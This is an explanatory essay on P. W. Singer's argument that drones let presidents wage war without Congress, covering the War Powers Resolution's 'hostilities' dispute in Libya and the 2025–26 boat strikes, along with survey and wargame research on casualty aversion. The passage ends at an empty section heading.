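# P. W. Singer's "Do Drones Undermine Democracy?" and the war-powers argument

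## What Singer argued in January 2012

In "Do Drones Undermine Democracy?", a January 2012 opinion article in The New York Times, P. W. Singer argued that drones let presidents wage war without the American casualties that once made voters and Congress pay attention. Drones, or unmanned systems, are aircraft or other vehicles with no crew aboard. In 2012, people flew almost all of the aircraft remotely. The article appeared three months after NATO ended its air campaign in Libya, in which American drones had carried out strikes for six months without authorization from Congress.

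Singer, a political scientist by training, was then a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and the author of *Wired for War* (2009), a best-selling book on military robots. According to his website, *Full Site Text* (2026), he had also coordinated the defense policy task force of Barack Obama's presidential campaign, so he was criticizing a president he had helped to elect. P. W. Singer is not the Princeton philosopher Peter Singer.

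### The Constitution and the War Powers Resolution

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and control spending, and gives the president command of the armed forces. The boundary between these powers has been disputed for most of the country's history. In November 1973, after more than a decade of fighting in Vietnam and over 50,000 American deaths, Congress tried to settle the dispute by enacting the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto.

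The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) goes through the law section by section. Its main demands on a president are these:

- Consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending US forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are imminent.
- Report to Congress within 48 hours of doing so. Presidents must also report when they send forces equipped for combat into a foreign country, even if no fighting is in prospect.
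- End the use of force 60 days after making the report on hostilities, or after the date when the report was due, unless Congress has declared war, authorized the operation, extended the period or cannot meet because of an attack on the United States. The president can take up to 30 more days by certifying that the safety of the troops requires it during their withdrawal.

The 60-day clock determines what happens if Congress does nothing. If the clock is running, the operation has to stop when the time runs out. If the clock never started, the operation can go on unless opponents pass a measure to end it, which the president can veto.

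Whether the 60-day clock starts depends on the meaning of "hostilities", which the law does not define. The House committee that reported the bill in 1973 read the word broadly, to include confrontations in which no shots had been fired but there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. Under one of its closing provisions, the law grants the president no authority to use force that he did not already have. It therefore gives little support to the view, held by some lawyers and officials, that a president may fight any war he chooses for 60 days.

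### The argument, step by step

Singer wrote for a newspaper and did not number his claims. Put in order, they run as follows:

1. The old ties between Americans and their wars have gone. There is no draft, and less than 0.5 percent of adults serve on active duty. Congress last declared war in 1942, against Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. In the Second World War 85 million Americans bought $185 billion of war bonds; in the decade before 2012 they bought none, and the richest 5 percent got a tax cut.
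2. One barrier remained, the risk to American lives, and drones remove it. A president who sends a drone does not send anyone's son or daughter, and no family receives a condolence letter.
3. Politicians who no longer fear that letter, or the effect of casualties on voters and the news media, treat the decision to use force less seriously.
4. Congress stops debating and voting on operations that earlier generations would have called wars.
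5. A precedent forms. Presidents come to need approval only for operations that put Americans in harm's way, and they can wage war by other means as they see fit.

The opening claim that Congress has not declared war since 1942 is true, but it does not show that Congress has had no say since then. Congress can also approve a war by ordinary statute, as it did in September 2001, when it authorized force against those responsible for that month's attacks and those who harbored them.

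Singer's argument depends largely on the claim that leaders use force more carelessly when their own troops are not at risk, because they then risk less with voters, the press and Congress. He supports this claim with examples but does not compare drone operations with similar ones that used crewed aircraft. Two days later, the political scientist Charli Carpenter replied with *Bad Predator?* (2012), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva that separated the causal claims the article had combined.

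### The evidence Singer offered

Singer began by writing that the US military had more than 7,000 unmanned aircraft and another 12,000 unmanned machines on the ground, and that in 2011 they carried out hundreds of strikes in six countries. He added that no major Western aerospace company had a new manned combat aircraft in research and development. That claim no longer holds. Stassis (2026) reported in *F-47 program producing test aircraft, on schedule for 2028 flight* that Boeing's F-47, a crewed fighter, is due to fly in 2028 and that the US Air Force plans to buy at least 185 of them. In Britain, BAE Systems is well advanced with a test aircraft for a fighter that three nations are developing together, according to Aviation Week's *BAE Combat Air Demonstrator Progresses Critical GCAP De-Risk Efforts*. The mistake does little harm to Singer's argument, because a president who wants to avoid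 casualties needs only enough drones for the operation in hand, however many crewed fighters the military has.

The United States had carried out more than 300 drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004, and in more than seven years Congress had not held one vote for or against them. This is Singer's strongest example of scale, since few people would call 300 airstrikes a minor operation. It is weaker evidence that drones caused Congress's inaction, because the CIA ran the campaign as a covert action, a type of secret operation that presidents report to the intelligence committees of Congress under separate rules. Secrecy could explain the missing vote whether or not the aircraft had pilots.

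Singer compared the drone campaign with the May 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, in which Navy SEALs spent 40 minutes on the ground in Pakistan. One of Obama's advisers praised the decision to launch the raid as the bravest by any recent president, but Singer noted that hardly anyone talked about the decisions behind the 300 drone strikes in the same country. The comparison suggests that leaders agonize more, and get more credit, when American lives are at stake, but it does not show that risk gets Congress involved. Congress did not vote on the raid either, and *The Silence and the Drones* (2012), a critique from the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that the White House had planned it in complete secrecy.

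American drones began operating over Libya on April 23, 2011. By Singer's count they carried out at least 146 strikes, the last of which hit Muammar el-Qaddafi's convoy on October 20. They also found the targets for most of NATO's crewed jets. The strikes continued well past the 60-day limit. The White House argued that the limit did not apply, in part because the operation involved no ground troops and no serious threat of US casualties. Singer thought this was setting a precedent, because a president had used the absence of risk as a legal reason to continue without Congress.

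He went further and wrote that making the operation unmanned had been critical both to starting it without authorization and to continuing it. His claim about the start does not fit the dates. According to Druck's *Droning on* (2012), a law review note sympathetic to Singer's thesis, American forces opened the campaign on March 19 with Tomahawk cruise missiles and bombing by crewed warplanes. Armed drones joined five weeks later. The operation as a whole was not unmanned either. In October 2011, Fox News reported 145 drone strikes alongside thousands of other missions, in a campaign that involved more than 70 US aircraft.

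On June 21, 2011, the US Navy lost a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, on an unarmed surveillance flight over the Libyan coast. Singer wrote that the loss would have been a disaster if a crew had been aboard, with Americans dead or in Qaddafi's hands. He claimed that the story did not even make the next day's newspapers. However, Hennigan reported it on a Los Angeles Times blog the same day in *NATO confirms helicopter drone crashed in Libya* (2011), and Democracy Now! covered it on June 22 in *NATO Admits Loss of Libya Drone* (2011).

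Singer was right that no political crisis followed the loss of the drone. Libyan state television had claimed that government forces shot down an Apache, an attack helicopter with a crew of two. NATO's spokesman denied losing any attack helicopter, said the missing aircraft was a drone, and promised to look into the cause. It is hard to imagine the matter ending there if the Libyan claim had been true.

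**Central Africa.** In October 2011, Obama notified Congress that he was sending about 100 troops to help Ugandan and other forces hunt the leaders of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group known for massacres and kidnapping. By Singer's count, the 145th drone strike in Libya took place the same week. Singer wrote that members of Congress applauded Obama for telling them about the troops but did nothing about the much larger operation in Libya, where he was ignoring their law.

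The contrast is ironic, but the two cases fall under different duties. Obama's notice, the White House's *Letter from the President to the Speaker of the House of Representatives*, described the troops as "combat equipped" advisers who would fight only in self-defense. The War Powers Resolution requires a report on forces equipped for combat, but that report does not start the 60-day clock. The dispute over Libya was about authorization. So the example shows a president following the part of the law that required only a letter and avoiding the part that could have stopped him.

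### Limits of the claim, and three side arguments

Singer wrote of the drone strikes, "I do not condemn these strikes; I support most of them." He proposed neither a ban on drones nor a new statute, and he closed the article by reminding readers that the Constitution did not leave war to the executive branch alone. He hardly mentioned civilian deaths, the main subject of the drone debate at the time.

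Singer's argument also extended beyond aircraft to all technologies that take humans off the battlefield. He named Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, as another example. This breadth makes the argument harder to limit, because if the absence of a crew is what matters, cruise missiles raise the same difficulty, and presidents were firing those long before they had armed drones.

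Singer also made three shorter points. He said that strikes can create the enemies they are meant to kill, and that the Predator strikes in Pakistan had drawn Faisal Shahzad, who tried to bomb Times Square in 2010, into terrorism. Close to 50 other countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Iran, had unmanned technology and might one day follow the CIA's example by striking outside declared war zones. And when the CIA runs an air campaign, civilian political appointees oversee it and civilian lawyers advise on it, in place of military officers. None of these points depends on his claim about casualties and Congress. The point about Shahzad slightly weakens that claim, because American voters would feel the effects of an attack on New York.

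### Where the argument came from

Singer's worry begins from a premise that Senator John Warner, an early champion of drones, had already used to argue for buying them. Warner said at a hearing in 2000 that the country would never again accept casualties on the historical scale, and that the military should therefore move toward unmanned vehicles for its riskiest missions. Shea (2016) quoted him in *Warfare under the radar*, a profile of Singer that the *Princeton Alumni Weekly* first printed in December 2012.

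Singer (2009) describes the origin of the condolence letter in *Robots at War*, a magazine version of material from *Wired for War*. A roadside bomb in Iraq destroyed a PackBot, a 42-pound robot that a Navy bomb disposal team used to inspect explosives. The team's chief wrote to the manufacturer as an officer would write to a bereaved family, and took comfort that a robot has no mother to write to.

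The essay also supplies the theory, which the newspaper article had little room for. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that states whose people have a voice in the decision to fight will choose more wisely than kings do. Colonel R. D. Hooker, an Army brigade commander whom Singer quoted, described two links that make this work: soldiers and their families have their own blood at stake, and a free press spreads the sense of loss to everyone else. Singer feared that robots would cut both. He called unmanned systems "the ultimate break between the public and its military", in a passage that Druck places at pages 319–20 of the book, and he ran through the same list of vanished ties, including the draft, war taxes and war bonds. (He gave the last declaration of war as 1941, which the 2012 article corrects to 1942.)

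The 2009 text is more tentative. Singer wrote that the bars to war "may well" hit the ground, and he attributed much of the prediction to others, such as the former Pentagon official Lawrence Korb, who expected "more Kosovos and less Iraqs". By 2012 he wrote in the present tense that the barriers had gone, and he cited Libya as his proof.

The earlier version also takes more account of the 1990s. It treats the Kosovo air war of 1999 and the 1998 strikes on Al Qaeda camps, neither of which involved armed drones, as models for the low-risk force that drones would encourage. The newspaper article leaves that decade out. In it, Singer wrote that combat and risk went together for "the first 200 years of American democracy" and that in the age of drones they no longer do. The sentence may be literally defensible, since 200 years from the founding ends at about 1989, but it skips the years in which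 American leaders learned to fight from a safe distance with crewed bombers and cruise missiles.

Singer repeated the argument often and changed it little. In a radio interview two months before the article, which Brookings' *War By Remote Control* (2011) reproduces in part, he counted 307 strikes in Pakistan and said the technology lets a government "disentangle" combat from risk. By September 2012, when he spoke to Shea, the count was almost 350, with almost 50 more in Yemen, and there had still been no vote. He told Shea he was an analyst, not an advocate. Late that year he published a version that reused whole paragraphs of the original, and CNAS quoted them at length to dispute their history, beginning with the wars the United States fought without a declaration before 1812.

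## How strikes without troops at risk escaped the War Powers Resolution

The 60-day clock applies only to "hostilities", and Congress and the executive branch have disagreed about that word almost since the law passed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee explained in its 1973 report that the drafters had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they considered the new word "somewhat broader in scope". Two years later the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a narrower working definition of "hostilities" as a situation in which American units are "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". He defined imminent hostilities as a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire.

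An exchange of fire needs two sides, so if US forces strike from a place where nobody can hit them, a government lawyer can argue that no exchange is taking place, however many people the strikes kill. That argument is much weaker under the committee's reading, because it covers even confrontations in which nobody has fired.

Brian Finucane, a former State Department official, compared the two definitions of "hostilities" in Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*. He gives more weight to the committee's explanation, written before Congress enacted the law over a veto, than to the executive branch's later redefinition. The history supports him. In 1973 Congress was also trying to cut off money for President Nixon's bombing of Cambodia, so legislators angry about that bombing are unlikely to have meant to exempt air campaigns.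 Representative Clement Zablocki, a key architect of the law, said the administration's determination to keep bombing regardless of Congress had "really helped" the bill.

However, the statute does not include the committee's explanation. *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (Just Security, 2026), which Finucane co-wrote, accepts that Congress would have had a much stronger position if it had put the explanation in a definitions section.

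### Libya in 2011

The Libya campaign began on March 19, 2011. President Obama had to report to Congress within 48 hours, and the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran from that deadline to May 20, less than four weeks after armed drones joined the campaign. The operation continued past that date without congressional authorization.

In June, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the decision before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He did not challenge the constitutionality of the law. He argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities, because of four factors in combination:

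1. The mission was limited. US forces played a "supporting role" in a NATO operation that enforced a UN Security Council resolution.
2. The exposure of US forces was limited. There were no American ground troops, and Libyan forces posed no effective threat to the aircraft.
3. The risk of escalation was limited, again because there were no ground troops.
4. The military means were limited. American airstrikes went no further than suppressing air defenses for the no-fly zone and "limited strikes by Predator unmanned aerial vehicles against discrete targets".

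Obama sided with Koh over the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose opinions normally settle legal questions within the executive branch. Finucane cites *Power Wars*, a book by the journalist Charlie Savage, on the split among the government's lawyers.

Many in Congress rejected the argument. In a text approved with support from both parties, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee stated that US operations in Libya since April 4 "constitute hostilities within the meaning of the War Powers Resolution", and it expressly included "precision strikes by unmanned aerial vehicles". The text never became law. John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, wrote to Obama that the president would be breaking the law unless he obtained authorization or withdrew.

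Representative Dennis Kucinich sued over the matter, but a federal district court dismissed *Kucinich v. Obama* (2011) for lack of standing, meaning the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of injury that would entitle them to sue. The judge therefore did not decide what "hostilities" means. Druck lists earlier suits against President Reagan that courts had also dismissed without enforcing the law. No ruling or statute contradicted Koh's reading, so it stood as a precedent that later administrations could use.

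The administration had some defenders, including the legal scholar Stephen Griffin. In *Obama's Way of War* (2012), he accepts that Koh's argument was "widely derided" but considers the dispute over one word a distraction. He argues that Libya was never close to being a war or likely to become one, and that the Constitution's framers did not design its war clause for small operations around the world. He thinks Congress should ask presidents for regular consultation on strategy instead of reports that "start arbitrary clocks". His argument is a better defense of the operation than of Koh's reading of the statute. He also leaves out how the clock helps Congress, since a president who has to obtain a vote by a fixed date has a reason to consult.

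### Were drones critical to the Libya operation?

Armed drones joined too late to have been critical to starting the war, but a weaker version of Singer's claim, about low risk rather than drones, fits the dates better. The Office of Legal Counsel had accepted that Obama could begin the operation on his own authority because it fell short of "war" in the constitutional sense. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*, the office defined war as prolonged and substantial fighting, "typically involving exposure of U.S. military personnel to significant risk". Low risk to Americans was therefore part of the legal case from the beginning, and cruise missiles and crewed jets facing weak defenses kept that risk low enough without armed drones.

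Singer's claim about continuing the war is harder to dismiss. If every American aircraft over Libya had carried a crew, Koh's points about the mission and escalation would have been the same, since they depended on NATO, the UN resolution and the absence of ground troops. His point about exposure would have been weaker but still usable, because American crews were already flying missions over Libya when he testified, and he treated the threat to them as negligible.

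Using crewed jets would have weakened Koh's point about means more than his other points. He could describe the attacks on ground targets as a limited number of Predator strikes. If crewed jets had carried out the 146 strikes that Singer counted by October, Koh would have had to defend what looked much more like an ordinary bombing campaign.

Without drones, Libyan forces could also have undermined the argument by shooting down one jet and killing or capturing its crew, whereas the loss of the Fire Scout drone in June left it intact. On balance, drones made it easier to continue the campaign past the deadline, but "critical" is too strong, because most of Koh's reasoning would have applied to any air campaign against an enemy that could not effectively shoot back.

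Presidents had also found a way around the 60-day limit that didn't require drones and worked even when Americans were under fire. During clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration reported each exchange of fire as a separate event, sometimes adding that it considered the matter closed, so the 60 days started again with the next clash. Finucane calls this "salami-slicing", and Just Security describes Obama using the same tactic in 2014, early in the campaign against the Islamic State.

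### Pakistan: the CIA and the 2001 authorization

Koh needed his argument because no statute authorized the war in Libya. The drone campaign in Pakistan, Singer's main example of congressional silence, had two other legal grounds for avoiding the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit.

One way to avoid the War Powers Resolution was to have the CIA carry out the strikes. The resolution regulates the use of US armed forces, and the CIA is a civilian agency. The executive branch can therefore treat a covert CIA strike as outside the law's wording, and so exempt from its 60-day limit, even if the Air Force flies the same type of aircraft and fires the same missile. Drones made this practice more useful by letting the CIA run a long air campaign, but the practice is much older. Griffin compares Obama's reliance on covert strikes with President Eisenhower's expansion of the CIA's secret operations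 in the 1950s.

The 2001 authorization also helped the strikes escape the War Powers Resolution, whose clock applies only to hostilities that Congress has not authorized. Griffin considers the 2001 law "clear authority" for drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. The law covered organizations and individuals as well as states, and it plainly allowed for action in several countries. Obama relied on it, together with other acts of Congress, as legal authority to continue the war against Al Qaeda.

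Congress voted for the wider war almost three years before the strikes in Pakistan began, which complicates Singer's point that it held no vote on more than 300 of them. He can still object that this consent was old and general. Griffin notes that the Bush administration never discussed with Congress whether the war would extend to multiple countries, and suggests that 2011, the year of bin Laden's death, might have been a wise time to ask for a new vote. But the same authorization covered the ground war in Afghanistan, where thousands of American troops were at risk, so drones alone cannot explain the lack of a new vote.

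### The boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, US forces struck a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs. The White House reported the strike to Congress on September 4, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit fell on November 3. Congress had not authorized the strikes, and the administration relied on the president's constitutional powers. By November 2, the administration said, the military had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

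Shortly before the deadline, T. Elliot Gaiser, head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. The same office had opposed that argument in the case of Libya.

A senior official told the Washington Examiner (*Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*, 2025) that the War Powers Resolution, even at its broadest, applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". The official said the operation consisted of "precise strikes conducted largely by unmanned aerial vehicles", launched from naval vessels too far away for the crews of the targeted boats to endanger any Americans.

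This is very close to the precedent that Singer predicted in 2012. But the official's argument depends more on distance than on drones. The word "largely" leaves room for strikes by crewed aircraft, and the US force in the region included fighters, patrol planes and at least one gunship as well as Reaper drones. A gunship crew out of range of anyone on a speedboat would meet the same test, as would sailors who launched a cruise missile.

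The official's argument fits the 1975 definition fairly well, because people in an open motorboat do not exchange fire with a distant aircraft. Finucane rejects that definition for the reasons given above and adds three objections based on the executive branch's own conduct.

He points out that presidents of both parties had reported strikes with standoff weapons, which are launched from beyond the target's reach, as hostilities. His examples are President Clinton's cruise missile attacks on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, Obama's strikes on Houthi radar sites in Yemen in 2016, and Trump's strikes on the Syrian government in 2017 and 2018. These examples contradict the claim that the law had only ever applied to Americans in danger. They are weaker evidence about the 60-day deadline, because the operations all ended quickly and no president had to decide whether to stop when it arrived.

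The report of September 4 is harder for the administration to explain. The resolution requires an initial report when forces enter hostilities or when combat-equipped forces enter a foreign country. The second had not happened, so Just Security argues that the administration must have regarded the first strike as hostilities. Two months later, the administration did not treat the same kind of attack on the same kind of target as hostilities.

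Finucane's remaining objection concerns the administration's claim that the United States was in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels, which it used to justify killing suspected smugglers instead of arresting them. The House committee had chosen "hostilities" because it was the broader term, and on that reading an armed conflict without hostilities makes no sense. This is also a reply to the possible defense that the two terms need not match because "armed conflict" is a term of international law and "hostilities" a term of a US statute.

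In March 2026 the administration still reported "hostilities" in Ecuador after military action against what it called the facilities of narco-terrorists, according to The Intercept's *Trump Has Already Spent at Least $4.7 Billion Attacking Latin America*. That could be consistent with its theory if it believed Americans were at greater risk on land.

**Comparison with Libya.** Koh relied on four factors. The official's statement rests mainly on one of them.

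| Koh's factor | Libya, 2011 | Boat strikes, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Support for NATO under a UN resolution | A US campaign without a UN resolution |
| Exposure of US forces | No ground troops and no effective threat to aircraft | People on the boats cannot reach US forces |
| Risk of escalation | Low, without ground troops | Not addressed in the official's statement |
| Military means | Suppression of air defenses and limited drone strikes | "Precise strikes", largely by drones |

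Koh's test would have been hard to meet because escalation was a real possibility. The administration was building up forces near Venezuela when the deadline passed, and in January 2026 US forces attacked the country and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Under the 2025 argument, safety from return fire is sufficient. If that is right, a president can bomb for any length of time and on any scale, provided that the other side cannot hit back.

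### What Congress and the courts did

The strikes continued for more than a year after the deadline. The Jamaica Gleaner's *US military kills two in strike on alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the death toll at at least 248 after an attack on December 5, 2026. Nearly three-quarters of those deaths came after the campaign should have stopped, if the clock applied. UPI had counted 73 disclosed strikes by November 30, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026).

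Death counts differ slightly because some people went missing. The Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group, had already counted 249 deaths by November 30. That total, reported in *US Boat Strike Kills Six After Month-Long Pause* (2026), includes 23 people who survived a strike but were not recovered.

Before the deadline, in the fall of 2025, the Senate voted on a joint resolution to block further strikes in the Caribbean, but it failed. On September 2, 2026, the first anniversary of the campaign, four senior House Democrats introduced another measure to end it (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution*, 2026). That measure had not stopped the strikes by December, when Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, was urging Congress to use the annual defense authorization bill instead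 (Bert, *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*, 2026).

The dispute over "hostilities" could weaken these measures too. Congress can fast-track resolutions that remove US forces from hostilities. Finucane warns that a president who denies that standoff strikes are hostilities could also claim that such a resolution does not apply to those strikes.

The administration classified the Office of Legal Counsel's main opinion on the strikes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, The Wall Street Journal reported that the opinion's central argument was that the conflict fell below the level of a "war" requiring authorization from Congress. The office had used the same threshold for Libya. That threshold concerns the president's power to begin an operation, which is a separate question from whether the 60-day limit applies.

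Charles Dunlap, a former deputy head of the Air Force's legal corps, was more sympathetic to the strikes than Finucane was. He said their legality depended heavily on the facts, but thought the administration was harming its own case by not explaining its reasoning.

Civil liberties groups, including the ACLU, sued to obtain the opinion. On September 30, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer ordered the government to give it to him within two weeks so that he could decide in private whether to release it. Klasfeld's *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo* (2026) reports that he rejected claims that attorney-client privilege and the confidentiality of internal deliberations protected the document. He found that the Pentagon had treated the opinion as its effective law on the strikes, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026). He left open whether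 the opinion was protected as confidential advice to the president, and he did not rule on whether the strikes were lawful.

Ecuadorian fishermen who survived one attack have also sued, and so have relatives of two Trinidadians killed in another. Unlike Kucinich, these plaintiffs can point to direct personal harm, which should make standing less of an obstacle. A court could still decide their cases without interpreting "hostilities".

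In December 2025, Singer wrote about the operation's cost in Defense One. His article, *Sinking speedboats with a supercarrier*, argued that debates over legality had obscured how much the United States was spending. It did not discuss war powers, though it mentioned in passing that no US casualties had been reported. The fleet had cost more than $40 billion to buy, while the crews of the boats reportedly earned $500 a trip. Singer expected the expense to push Trump to either bring the forces home or start "an actual" war. The attack on Venezuela came a month later, and the boat strikes continued afterward.

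## Whether removing casualties makes force easier to choose

The boat strikes came close to Singer's legal prediction, but his political claim, that leaders use force more readily when their own troops are safe, needs a different kind of evidence. Charli Carpenter asked for it on January 24, 2012. In her post on Duck of Minerva, she wrote that she wanted "more than rhetorical arguments" and listed five causal claims that she found in the article. She applied them to standoff weapons in general:

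1. Standoff weapons make armed conflict easier, and therefore more likely.
2. They blur the line between civilian and military roles.
3. They make democratic leaders more likely to skip public debate before using force.
4. Public debate makes conflict between states less likely.
5. The danger to a country's own citizens restrains decisions to start wars.

Carpenter thought all five were plausible but poorly supported. Singer's argument depends most on the last, because if danger to Americans does not hold presidents back, removing it would not make force easier to choose. Carpenter doubted this one because governments can trick citizens into wars. She suggested comparing democracies with and without conscription. Most later research on drones used survey experiments instead.

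### Casualties and public support

Earlier research on casualties and public support looked at wars already under way. Walsh and Schulzke review it in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). John Mueller found that public support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam dropped sharply after the first losses and more slowly after that. Others think casualties have a weaker effect. James Burk found that support for the US mission in Somalia had fallen before the battle that killed 18 American soldiers, and other scholars concluded that voters care more about whether a war is likely to succeed than about casualties.

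These studies cannot show how often fear of casualties prevents a war, because a war that never started has no casualty figures to compare with the polls. Ordinary polls on drones do not help much either. In February 2013, Gallup found that 65 percent of Americans supported drone strikes on terrorists overseas, but it did not ask about the same strikes by crewed aircraft.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argued in Good Authority that pollsters had built the government's assumptions into their questions, for example by asking about "high-level terrorism suspects" and leaving out whether the strikes had legal authorization. In 2014 she ran an experiment that varied the wording to see whether the pollsters' phrasing was hiding public reservations. According to Walsh and Schulzke's review, support falls when questions mention human costs or broken norms.

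A survey experiment can deal with both problems. Researchers invent a mission and randomly assign people to read different versions of it. If the versions differ only in the weapon used, the weapon should explain any difference in support.

For *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), Walsh and Schulzke wrote 12 versions of a news story about a planned US attack in Yemen. In each version, the attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops for one of four purposes: fighting terrorists, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, stopping mass killings, or protecting a government from overthrow. The researchers recruited about 300 people to read each version through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

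Readers expected the fewest American casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. They preferred drones to ground troops for all four purposes, but the effect was small, about the size of the difference between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke called Singer's prediction "probably too strong" because a shift of that size would matter mainly when the public was almost evenly divided.

For their 2018 book, Walsh and Schulzke repeated the counterterrorism version of their experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and with 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk. Large shares of both groups supported the attack whatever the weapon. In the representative sample, the odds of giving the strongest support were 28 percent lower for an attack by paratroopers than for one by drones. Respondents thought the drone attack would cost fewer American lives, but not that it was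 more likely to succeed or to spare civilians. Walsh and Schulzke therefore attributed the gap to concern about US casualties.

Walsh later helped undercut this result. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, pointed out that leaders may choose drones for places especially dangerous to ground troops. People who read about a drone strike may therefore picture a different conflict from those who read about paratroopers, even if the rest of the story is identical. In three experiments, they told readers that the weather had determined the choice of weapon, and support for drones and ground troops then did not differ. At least part of the earlier gap may have come from what people assumed about the conflict.

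Singer's argument also requires drones to be easier to choose than crewed jets, because presidents could already bomb from the air at little risk. The evidence is mixed. In the 2015 experiment, people preferred drones to crewed aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killings. In 2018, neither sample showed a significant difference between the two. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that Americans have come to see all air war as fairly safe, after decades in which few enemies could shoot down a US jet.

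If so, drones should make the most political difference against an enemy with strong air defenses. But the drones of the time were least useful in those conflicts, because they were slower than crewed jets and easier to shoot down.

Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald tested the effect of danger to aircrews in CNAS's *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016). They asked a representative sample of 2,148 Americans to choose between drones, crewed aircraft, either one, or no strike. Drones were the choice of 58 percent when the enemy had advanced missiles and fighters, but of 23 percent when it could not threaten aircrews. The share that wanted no strike did not change significantly.

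Danger changed which aircraft people wanted but had little effect on whether they wanted a strike. This is only limited evidence against Singer, because drones were always one of the options. Some of the 58 percent might have opposed the strike if it had required risking a pilot, but the survey did not measure how many.

The study also found that people tended to reject strikes by either drones or crewed aircraft when the target had little value to national security. This is harder to reconcile with Singer's argument, because the drone option did not make a minor operation popular. Across ten questions about real adversaries, drones led crewed aircraft by an average of 15 percentage points, and Schneider and Macdonald estimated that using drones might raise approval of airstrikes by only 10 to 15 percent.

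Some of these preferences may not be firm. More than half of respondents failed to identify the Predator as an armed drone, and 21 percent thought the F-16, a crewed fighter, was unmanned.

### How officials use drones and react to losing them

Voters do not order strikes, so their answers are only indirect evidence about leaders. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* offers more direct evidence because it surveyed 656 people with an interest in defense, 48 percent of whom had served in the military. It also surveyed 259 members of the American public and 263 members of the Indian public. Respondents read about a territorial dispute that involved either drones or crewed aircraft.

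All three groups were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft into the disputed area, where the aircraft had a 50 percent chance of being shot down. Almost 52 percent of the American public sample approved of sending drones. CNAS reports that approval "dropped by 10 percent" for crewed aircraft, but the drop was probably larger, because CNAS also describes the 27-point gap on the next question as much smaller than this one.

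The next question was about shooting down the other side's aircraft. In the American public sample, 72 percent approved if it was a drone and 45 percent if it had a crew. On the last question, about retaliation, 23 percent wanted to shoot down the next enemy plane after losing a drone, compared with 64 percent after losing a crewed aircraft. The experts answered much as the American public did. Indians were more willing than Americans to retaliate for a drone, and the type of aircraft made no significant difference to their answers.

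Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, studied retaliation in more depth in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to the fictional state of Katunia shooting down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone, and for the other three it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died.

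None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike in retaliation, while all three teams that lost a crew did. The teams that lost a drone instead proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force. One of them agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35.

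Seven teams is a very small sample, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers. They too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the crewed aircraft's pilot had been rescued. But the officers were responding to invented crises, and elected leaders may give more weight to public opinion. The games also began after an aircraft had been lost, so they did not test whether drones made officials more willing to send an aircraft. Lin-Greenberg cites other studies which found that presidents and national security officials were more likely to support deploying drones than crewed aircraft.

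**Iran, June 2019.** A real case followed the same pattern on June 20, when Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone that cost $130 million. President Trump prepared to strike Iran but called off the attack, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead. Trump wrote the next day that he had been told the strike would kill 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. He also said that a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference".

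The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) concludes that the absence of a crew kept the incident from starting a wider war. Trump's own explanation supports that, although he may have had other reasons to avoid a war with Iran. Lin-Greenberg describes a similar contrast from 2015. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's destruction of a Russian drone in October, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month. The quiet loss of the Fire Scout over Libya fits this pattern too.

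Singer treated casualties only as a restraint on war, but they can also create pressure to escalate one. In his 2025 book *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg argues that drones lead states to use force in more situations but make each confrontation less likely to grow. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that he also warns of "moral hazard", meaning that leaders who see drones as cheap may get into more confrontations. Whether drones lead to more war overall depends on which effect is larger, which experiments on single decisions cannot settle.

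### Do countries with armed drones fight more often?

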